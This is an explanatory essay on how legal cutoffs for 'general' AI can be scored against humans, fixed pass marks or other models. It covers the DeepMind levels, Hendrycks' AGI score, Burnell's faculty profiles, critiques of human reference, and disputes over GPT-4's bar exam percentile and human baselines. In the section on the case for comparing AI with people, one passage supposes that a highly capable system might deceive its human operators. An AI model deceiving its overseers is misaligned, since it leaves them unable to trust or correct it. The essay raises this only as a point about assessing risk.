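# Human-Referenced and Model-Referenced Scoring for AI Generality Cutoffs

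## What a generality cutoff is and what a score can be compared with

A generality cutoff is the line above which an AI system counts as general rather than narrow under a law or classification. A narrow system does one kind of job. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. General systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Some laws and proposals permit narrow systems but restrict general ones or put extra duties on them, so someone has to decide which systems are general.

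The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines in part as capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make that phrase measurable in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research service. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks".

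A generality cutoff sorts AI systems by the range of what they can do and how well they do it. Generality is not the same as danger, and other rules cover other hazards. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists generality as one of four properties of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and argues that each raises its own governance problems. A self-driving taxi, for example, can be highly autonomous and still narrow.

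### Breadth and competence

The European and American wordings each combine two decisions: how many kinds of task a system must be able to do (breadth), and how well it must do each of them (competence). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, keep the two apart as the columns and rows of a grid. AlphaFold outperforms every human in their grid and still sits in the narrow column, because it does so at one thing. ChatGPT as it stood in 2023 went into the general column, although on most tasks they rated it no more than somewhat better than an unskilled person. (Their rows are mostly human percentiles, with "competent" starting at the median skilled adult.)

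The decisions are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so counting the tasks requires first setting that level.

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), written while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, shows the problem with defining generality by breadth alone. A rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, and a count of possible tasks would include this one even though the program would do it badly. The paper says the draft definition at the time might even cover linear regression. It also cites a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups believed their systems were general-purpose and another 13% could not tell.

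A cutoff that counts tasks also depends on the list of tasks it uses. Moës's proposal, which Uuk and colleagues reproduce, would call a system general if it could foreseeably do ten or more tasks from an official EU list, but no such list existed. One substitute they considered, the American occupational database O*NET, has about 300 work activities at a coarse level and about 19,500 task statements at its most detailed. The detailed list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a system with one real skill could probably do ten of its tasks. A cutoff that tested competence but not breadth would have the opposite problem, since a chess engine can meet any standard of skill set for chess.

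Burden and colleagues tested the two decisions together on real models, varying both the level a model had to reach and how many of four broad cognitive domains (quantitative and logical reasoning is one) it had to reach it in. When models had to reach the level in all four domains, the number that qualified fell quickly as the level rose. Requiring only three domains let more models qualify, and a change of one domain often changed whether a model near the cutoff qualified.

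Breadth matters a good deal, but it is mainly a problem of drawing up and dividing a list of tasks. The subject here is competence, which raises a different problem because a score has no meaning until someone chooses what to compare it with.

### Two ways to read a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. A question may be a multiple-choice item or a whole programming job. The score is the total of the marks, usually given as a percentage of the maximum. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a large test of language models, each of the 1,000 questions is worth up to three marks, so the score is the total as a percentage of 3,000. A cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no. But the score alone doesn't show how hard the questions were, and 72% on very hard questions may reflect more ability than 95% on easy ones.

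Educational testers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. The psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War, as James Popham recounts in his ASCD article *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). Testers interpreted a trainee's score by where it ranked among the scores of earlier trainees. This worked well for choosing the best applicants for a limited number of places. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which authors revised their teaching materials until practically every student learned the content. Scores then bunched near the top, so ranking students against each other was no longer informative.

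In a 1963 article, Glaser separated two ways of reading a score. A norm-referenced score depends on "a relative standard", the results of some group. A criterion-referenced score depends on "an absolute standard of quality", meaning which tasks, of what difficulty, the person can do, regardless of who else can do them. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (Livingston, 1980) dates the term "criterion-referenced" to that article, but *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes a 1962 text by Glaser and Klaus that already uses it. The 1962 text gives the example of a machinist, who can be classed as apprentice, journeyman or master by the specific jobs he can carry out. His class does not change if all the other machinists in town get better.

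In Popham's example, a class has studied 250 difficult words, and a student correctly spells 90% of a representative sample. A criterion-referenced interpretation is that the student has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation could place the same student at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spelled. Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations of a test, not the test itself. For example, a school district can create an exam to find out who has mastered three mathematics skills and later publish percentile tables for the same exam.

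Under this distinction, an AI system's percentile among skilled adults and its position on a leaderboard are both norm-referenced scores, even though "human level" sounds like a fixed standard. They differ only in the reference group, meaning the people or models whose results supply the comparison. A human-referenced score gives a system's place in the results of a group of people, and a model-referenced score gives its standing relative to one or more other AI models. Neither score alone identifies a single task that the system can do.

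The choice of reference group still matters greatly, because the population of models changes faster than the human population. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) classifies ordinary AI benchmarking as norm-referenced and objects that no stable population of AI systems exists to serve as the norm. Developers train few systems at each scale before moving on, and researchers do not know whether training the same design on the same data would reliably produce similar systems. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a population of models a "very volatile" reference point.

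*Evaluating AI Evaluation* recommends moving towards criterion-referenced measures, though it acknowledges that they are harder to build. Describing what a level of reasoning consists of requires some theory of reasoning, while ranking test-takers requires only their results. Romero and colleagues add that criterion-referenced scales for different abilities have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to compare the number of two-digit figures someone can remember with a grade for self-monitoring. They propose building the scales from the demands of the tasks and then labelling each level with the share of people who would succeed at it. The types can therefore be combined, but a mixed scale like this inherits some of the problems of sampling people.

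### One result, three comparisons

In an invented example, a model solves 72% of a test. The median skilled adult solves 65%, the best current model solves 90%, and an authority has set a pass mark of 80%. A pass mark is a required level of performance on specified tasks, fixed before anyone tests the system.

| Kind of score | Comparison | Line | Model at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-referenced | Skilled adults | Their median, 65% | Passes by 7 points |
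| Criterion-referenced | The tasks themselves | Pass mark, 80% | Fails by 8 points |
| Model-referenced | Best current model | Its score, 90% | Fails by 18 points |

The model is competent when compared with humans, but not when compared with the pass mark or the best model, even though all the measurements are correct. A statute that used the word "competent" without specifying the comparison would therefore not determine how to classify this model.

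Some of the entries are also less informative than they seem. Scoring seven points above the median guarantees only that the model beats at least half of the adults. If the adults' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, 72% falls at about the 92nd percentile; with a standard deviation of 20 points, it falls at about the 64th. Burden and colleagues make this objection to comparisons with a human average, since two tests can have the same average but very different spreads of human scores. The 80% mark is a standard of skill only if the questions represent some described body of tasks; otherwise it applies only to this particular test.

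### Scale, point and revision rule

People arguing about cutoffs often conflate three choices that a rule-maker can make separately: which scale to place systems on, where to draw the line on that scale, and what rule to follow for changing the scale or the line later.

Testing specialists have confused a scale with a cutoff point on it for decades, partly because of the word "criterion". Livingston finds two ideas in Glaser's own article, an absolute standard and a specification of what the test covers, and later writers emphasized one or the other. Popham takes the criterion to be the body of skill or knowledge and considers it a mistake to treat it as a required level. Fulcher and Svalberg go further and call the shift in meaning a corruption, since cut scores were not part of the original idea. They quote the language tester Bachman, who calls defining the scale and setting a cut-off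 "two quite distinct issues". One can accept this distinction without agreeing that the shift is a corruption. A law that sorts systems into two classes needs a cutoff, but describing a scale well does not determine where to put it.

In the invented case, moving the cutoff point reverses every verdict in the table, even though the scales stay the same. Lowering the pass mark to 70% makes the model pass, as does requiring 75% of the best model's score, which works out to 67.5%. Raising the human line to the 75th percentile of adults, which is about 78% with the wider of the two spreads, makes the model fail.

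The effect is just as large with real models. Burden and colleagues report average ability scores for 15 language models on a scale of task demands. A cutoff of 3.5 includes eight of them, 4.0 includes four, and 4.5 includes only OpenAI's o1. They favour a cutoff near 4.0 because it seems to match intuition about which models are truly general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o's reported average is 3.90, so a cutoff of exactly 4.0 would exclude it.

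Drafters sometimes settle one choice and leave the other open. Moës's preferred definition, in the collection by Uuk and colleagues, was a system scoring "above x%" on an EU test suite for generality, which gives a scale (or a plan for one) but no cutoff. The wording from Sanders and Casar makes humans the reference group, but their summary does not specify which humans, or whether a system must match the typical person or the best.

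The revision rule gets the least attention, but *LLMEval-Fair* states one explicitly. Alongside the absolute score, it reports a relative score, which is the model's result as a percentage of the best model's result on the same questions. The best model at the time was ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, with an absolute score of 93.67. When a stronger model appears, evaluators can use it as the new reference and recalculate every relative score. A model with an absolute score of 72 would have a relative score of 76.9 with Doubao as the reference. If a new best model scored 97, that relative score would fall to 74.2, even if the lower-scoring model's answers stayed the same.

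Human-referenced cutoffs also need a revision rule, even though people change slowly. Romero and colleagues observe that a human baseline on one test is of little use once a harder test has replaced it. Someone must then test people on the new questions or find a way to link the two sets of results.

The rule for revising a cutoff can change what kind of cutoff it is. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold periodically in light of "new model performance data and evolving policy objectives", which is sensible for a method meant to last about two years. But if an authority used each review to adjust the threshold so that roughly the same share of models qualified, the cutoff would be model-referenced in practice, even if it were described as criterion-referenced. Conversely, if a statute sets the cutoff at one reference model's score on a fixed test and never updates it,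 that score works much like a pass mark.

### Two tests for a cutoff

One way to compare these cutoffs is by how they behave under benchmark saturation, when the best systems score so near a test's ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Glaser's students had saturated their exams by 1963. Suppose that in the invented case, ten models come to score between 98% and 99%. A rule that applies to any model within two points of the best would then apply to all ten, however different they are on harder work. The adult median of 65% and the pass mark of 80% would still separate weak models from strong ones, but the test would not help anyone set a higher cutoff.

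The other test is whether, and in what sense, the line stays in the same place as models improve. Suppose the ceiling is still some way off and the best score rises from 90% this year to 96% next year. A line at 75% of the best score then rises from 67.5% to 72%, so a model that scored 72% goes from comfortably above the line to exactly on it. The 80% pass mark still requires the same skill on the same tasks. If most new models exceed it, though, a rule that once covered a few exceptional systems will cover most of the market.

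## Human percentiles: the skilled-adult levels and later versions

Morris and colleagues use a grid that separates breadth from competence. They divide competence into five levels and define each by comparison with people. They published the levels in 2023 and have since revised them, renaming the fourth from Virtuoso to Exceptional.

| Level | Performance required | One of their narrow examples |
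|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, a chess computer |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, a later chess program |

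The same levels apply to general systems. A general system at level 2 is called a "Competent AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Morris and colleagues think this level matches many earlier definitions of AGI, and that reaching it may bring rapid social change. In 2023, they judged that no public system had reached it.

From level 2 upwards, the reference group for each task is a sample of "skilled" adults, meaning adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, it would include only adults who are literate and fluent in English. The paper does not always follow this rule. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". Most people draw badly, so beating 90% of all people is much easier than beating 90% of those who can draw.

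### Where the median skilled adult stands among all adults

The difference is largest for rare skills. Suppose one adult in 1,000 can read chest X-rays and everyone else does worse at it. Among 100,000 adults, 100 have the skill. The median skilled adult does better than 50 of these 100 and all 99,900 other adults. That is 99,950 people, which puts the median skilled adult at the 99.95th percentile of all adults.

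If a share *s* of adults has a skill and everyone else does worse, percentile *p* of the skilled group is percentile 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults, with *s* and both percentiles written as fractions.

| Share of adults with the skill | Competent | Expert | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50th | 90th | 99th |
| One in 2 | 75th | 95th | 99.5th |
| One in 100 | 99.5th | 99.9th | 99.99th |
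| One in 1,000 | 99.95th | 99.99th | 99.999th |

So a system that is only Competent at reading X-rays ranks higher among all adults than a system that is Exceptional at something everyone can do. These percentiles also depend heavily on who counts as skilled. If a tester included beginners, so that one adult in 100 had the skill, the Competent line would fall to the 99.5th percentile of all adults, and 500 people in 100,000 would meet it instead of 50.

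The reference group also changes from task to task. A Competent AGI would have to match the median radiologist at reading X-rays, the median tax lawyer on tax law, and the equivalent specialists on most other cognitive tasks. If the task list included many specialist skills, no single person would qualify. Under this rule, "Competent" can describe a range of skills that only a large group of people has between them, although the word suggests one ordinary capable person.

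### "Most" tasks, and no list of them

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, so its rating depends on what "most" means. If a system performs at Expert level or better on 400 of 1,000 tasks, at Competent level on 300 and at Emerging level on 300, it is at least Competent on 700. That makes it a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if "most" means 90%.

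Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks a system must be able to do. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since each person's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

"Levels of AGI" also does not propose a benchmark. It describes the job as too complex for one group of authors and says people from many institutions and disciplines should take part. Since nobody can list every task a general system might do, it suggests a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. It says testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A regulator who adopted the levels would get a scale and several possible cutoff points, but would still have to supply the tasks,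 the required share and the human results.

### A well-educated adult and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of tasks and a way to add up the results. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It bases the range of skills on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

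Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. Mathematics, for instance, has five parts worth two points each. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, earned two points for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, for a total of four out of ten. GPT-5, released in 2025, earned all ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
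| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026, although newer ones had long since replaced both. The framework is a set of task descriptions that people apply by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it less likely to go out of date than a fixed set of questions, but it also lets two graders give the same model different scores.

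GPT-5's score of 57% reflects the tasks it completed, regardless of how many people can complete them. The score is therefore closer to a criterion-referenced score than to a percentile, and it does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people. The well-educated adult is a reference for choosing the tasks and defining a full score, but even there the label is imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree alone would not be enough. Many people whom a court would call well educated could therefore score below 100%.

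*A Definition of AGI* differs most from the levels in how it treats specialist skill. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what well-educated individuals often can do, and they explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of those people's combined knowledge. The skilled-adult rule comes close to requiring that aggregate. A system could score 100% on their scale even if it read X-rays worse than the median radiologist.

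AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article by the framework's team, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". GPT-5 did earn roughly half the points, but points are a poor measure of the remaining distance. Of the 43 points it lacked, seven were for speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Another ten were for storing new long-term memories, where neither model had made measurable progress. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

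*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same weakness by changing how the ability scores are combined. It treats general intelligence as adequate performance across all the abilities, and calculates totals using a range of exponents. Usually, this means raising each ability score to a power, averaging the results and then undoing the power. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents make weak abilities count more. With the scores above, an exponent of one half reduces GPT-5's total from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As the exponent approaches zero, both totals fall to zero, because each model scored zero for memory storage. Whether GPT-5 passes a 50% cutoff would therefore depend on the choice of exponent, which is unrelated to how people perform.

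### A representative sample of adults with secondary education

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris. They object that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework has ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

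They propose to test a system in three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that developers cannot have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, and set out the ten percentages as a profile.

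The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school, in the United States). Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability, which favours a wide sample. But they also want to predict performance in real situations, many of which require knowledge that people usually gain through schooling.

The profiles have no total score, so a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another. A system below the median on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle in some real settings. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The 99th percentile is preferred to the sample's best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

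If people's results on the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but a typical member of the sample would still fall below the median on at least one.

The paper profiles hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post about the framework, Google opened a contest for outside researchers to design tests of five faculties.

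The new reference group raises the cutoff for some abilities and lowers it for others. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of adults have finished upper secondary school and that, as before, one adult in 1,000 can read an X-ray. Of 100,000 adults, 60,000 are eligible for the sample and 100 have the skill. Even if all 100 are among the 60,000, the median person in that group cannot read an X-ray, and neither can the person at the 99th percentile, who ranks about 600th. On a test of this skill alone, a system could satisfy the highest of the three profiles and still fail to be Competent under the skilled-adult rule.

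For an ability that everyone has, such as remembering a short list, the education requirement cannot lower the line if people with more schooling do at least as well as those with less. The skilled-adult rule would put the line at the 50th percentile of all adults. If every adult with the required education outperformed every adult without it, the sample median would be at the 70th percentile of all adults. In practice the groups overlap, so the rise would be smaller.

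These effects matter less when a faculty score combines many tasks, since one specialist skill then has little weight. Still, a law about replacing specialists would need the skilled group from one DeepMind proposal, while a law about systems with the all-round abilities of an ordinary educated person would need something more like the sample that Burnell and colleagues describe in the other.

### The case for comparing AI with people

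One argument for human reference is that lawmakers can understand it. Morris and colleagues hope that shared definitions will help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria. A legislator with no training in testing can understand what it means for a system to match the median accountant and guess at some of the consequences, while a position on a scale of task demands needs much more explanation.

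The familiarity can mislead, though. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked under five families of definition whether current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under three others, including the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on the replacement of workers. He did the scoring himself and nobody has repeated it, but his point about what the phrase leaves out does not depend on the scores.

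Comparing AI with humans also helps show when it could replace human workers. An employer deciding whether to use an AI system will compare it with the people available for the job, who are roughly the group the skilled-adult rule uses. Morris and colleagues expect job losses to become a serious risk at the Expert level, as machine intelligence becomes able to replace human labour in more industries. They place OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, one level higher, at Exceptional.

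The link is weaker for tests of general mental ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work. Even the skilled-adult levels measure what a system could do, because Morris and colleagues deliberately leave out deployment, which also depends on law and social acceptance. Deployment depends on price too, which a percentile does not measure.

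Some safety concerns also require comparing a system with people. Morris and colleagues associate the most extreme risks mainly with the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its human operators across many domains might deceive them. Whether operators can catch a deception depends on how their abilities compare with the system's, so an absolute measure of the system's abilities would not be enough to assess this risk.

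### Whether people are general enough to be the standard

Several critics reject human reference because, they argue, people are not general. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Under this definition, a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would show that humans are not general. He offers several candidates, such as telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes, which narrow AI systems could already do. He also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's thought experiment about a device that scrambles the million or so nerve fibres leaving an eye into a fixed random order. LeCun is confident that the brain would never learn to see as well with the device as without it, even if it were fitted in infancy.

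In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues direct the argument at Morris and Hendrycks by name. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Ordinary computers now play far better than he does, so they consider him good at chess only relative to other humans, who are bad at it. They conclude that a definition of generality based on human abilities contradicts itself, and propose measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks instead.

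As the Carlsen example shows, a player's percentile among humans gives no information about how well chess can be played. It is still useful to someone choosing a player for a human tournament, and an employer replacing a human worker is in a similar position.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argues that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He adds that people invented chess as well as playing it. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can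 handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Hassabis defends the word "general" well, but his defence is little help in setting a cutoff, because nobody takes a test with unlimited time and memory, and a capacity that people have only in principle does not produce a percentile. His opponents rely on a standard that no law needs. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher François Chollet's observation that the theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, whereas the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection. A regulator cares about a still smaller selection, the tasks that affect people.

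Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this dependence on task selection precise by measuring generality as a system's average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within a stated budget of time, memory and other resources. The measure is undefined without the distribution. In an invented example, a person scores 0.9 at conversation and 0.1 at long multiplication, while a calculator scores 0 at conversation and 1 at multiplication. If conversation makes up 80% of the tasks, the person averages 0.74 and the calculator 0.20. If multiplication makes up 80%, the person averages 0.26 and the calculator 0.80. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define generality, partly because people differ so much and partly because their competence is tied to the tasks of their own environment.

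His argument counts against an unqualified phrase such as "human level" in a statute. It is much weaker against a rule that specifies its tasks, resources and reference group, because he says any claim of generality must include these details. He also defines a stricter measure, the score that a system reaches on all but a chosen fraction of tasks. This resembles the "most tasks" rule of Morris and colleagues, but specifies the percentage that their rule leaves out.

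In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accept that people fall short of universality but draw the opposite conclusion from the critics. As Erika Johnson reports for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual human has either. Chen, the lead author, says of large language models (LLMs) that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had also used humans as the standard and put GPT-5 at 57%. The two groups still disagree, partly about whether a system can be general while lacking something that nearly every person has, such as the ability to form lasting memories.

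Romero and colleagues defend a more limited use of human data. They use it only to fix the scale, and compare this with choosing the metre or the degree Celsius, which matters less than how well the instrument measures. This is a good defence of a human-based scale, but it does not justify a cutoff at the human median, because choosing a scale does not determine where on it a cutoff should be.

Even if people are an acceptable standard, human percentiles are hard to apply to tasks that no human can do, because any system that succeeds outperforms everyone, however weak it is compared with other machines. Morris and colleagues count such abilities as superhuman by definition, and suggest that decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals might be examples. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop capabilities that do not fit their taxonomy, and would add them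 in later versions. Until then, a cutoff that tests only what people can do could classify a system as narrow even if it had a wide range of abilities that no person has.

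## Choosing and measuring the human comparison group

Applying a cutoff such as "the 90th percentile of skilled adults" requires testing a sample of adults, and the result depends on who is in the sample and the test conditions. Changing either can move the same AI system across several levels, as happened with the best-known human percentile in AI.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test takers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

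The percentile was much less certain than the score. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish the distribution of scores, and states rarely do. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that the researchers who ran the simulation gave the percentile only in a footnote to their draft paper and based it on the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. States hold the exam in February and July, and most February candidates have failed it before. In the latest Illinois exams at the time, 68% of candidates passed in July and 43% in February.

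Eric Martínez, then a PhD student at MIT, kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

(For those who passed, his summary gives the 48th percentile and his detailed results the 45th.)

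The last two rows are estimates that assume a bell curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez took 287.6 as their average for the whole exam. He inferred the spread from pass rates in New York. With a standard deviation of about 34 points, which reproduces his result, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4's 298, and 30% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among the 70 in every 100 who pass, 32 score lower than GPT-4, or about 46%.

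The same GPT-4 exam answers would count as Expert on the skilled-adult levels when compared with the February group, Competent when compared with first-time candidates, and below Competent when compared with those who passed.

In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says first-time candidates make the most accurate comparison, but he would use those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. February test-takers are probably not the best comparison group for any purpose.

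Two of the original researchers, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection about repeat candidates. The published version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), focuses on pass marks. It puts GPT-4's score at 297, above the 260 to 273 points that states require, and this result doesn't depend on which group is used to calculate the percentile.

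The score also depends on how Katz and colleagues tested GPT-4. Two of them graded its written answers against examples of good answers and had outside lawyers check a sample. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading. Martínez objected that the graders had no official marking scheme or training in it. He estimated that nine fewer points on the written half would lower GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half.

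He also repeated the multiple-choice half with different instructions. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of questions correctly when he simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and detailed instructions. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates.

### What testers report about the people they tested

Unlike the bar exam, most AI benchmarks have no large body of real candidates, so their developers must recruit people to provide a human baseline to compare with a model's results. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread faults in these baselines. Testers used small samples or recruited whoever was easy to find, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report how uncertain the results were.

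Reporting only the average human score can hide that the sample was too small. Suppose 12 people average 65% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The population average could then plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 75%. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that said only that a model scored 70% and "humans" scored 65%.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about an image. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit for the people, and only one stated their screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but the papers report too little for readers to judge.

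To find out how much the missing details matter, researchers tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. People saw some images for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and others for as long as they liked. They saw the question either before or after the image. They answered 66.9% correctly with a brief look and the question afterwards, and 81.0% with unlimited viewing and the question first. Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored people in the first condition but only six in the second.

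The fall from 13 models to six comes from an extreme comparison, since a law is unlikely to give people only 80 milliseconds to look. But even when people could look for as long as they liked, seeing the question first raised their accuracy by 5.2 points, and that is an ordinary detail of test design.

The published human score on the V\* benchmark was 98.95%, but people in the new study scored only 60.6% even in the easiest condition, where guessing would give 50%. Kang and colleagues suggest some details were too small to make out at the fixed image size. They recommend letting people zoom in on such images, or stating that the display limited the human score. More generally, they recommend giving people and models the same questions and answer options, showing people the question first, and publishing the viewing conditions and the number of people who answered each question.

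*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for similar details: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks testers to justify any unusual way of summarising the human results. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) shows why, since its "human" score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem. The paper explains that the testers chose this measure because they thought many online participants had not tried hard, but a reader who saw only a chart line marked "human" would probably take it for an average.

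### How many people a high percentile needs

Measuring high percentiles reliably takes a large sample, however careful the reporting. In a random sample of 100 people, the chance that nobody belongs to the true top 1% of the population is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. A system exactly at the 99th percentile would therefore beat everyone in 37% of such samples. In another 37%, one person would beat it, and in the remaining 26%, two or more would. The sample would need 299 people to bring the chance of including nobody from the top 1% below 5%.

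The median is much easier to measure than the 99th percentile. A system at the true median would beat between 40 and 60 people in about 95% of samples of 100. A regulator could therefore check a median cutoff with a sample that would be nearly useless for a 99th-percentile cutoff.

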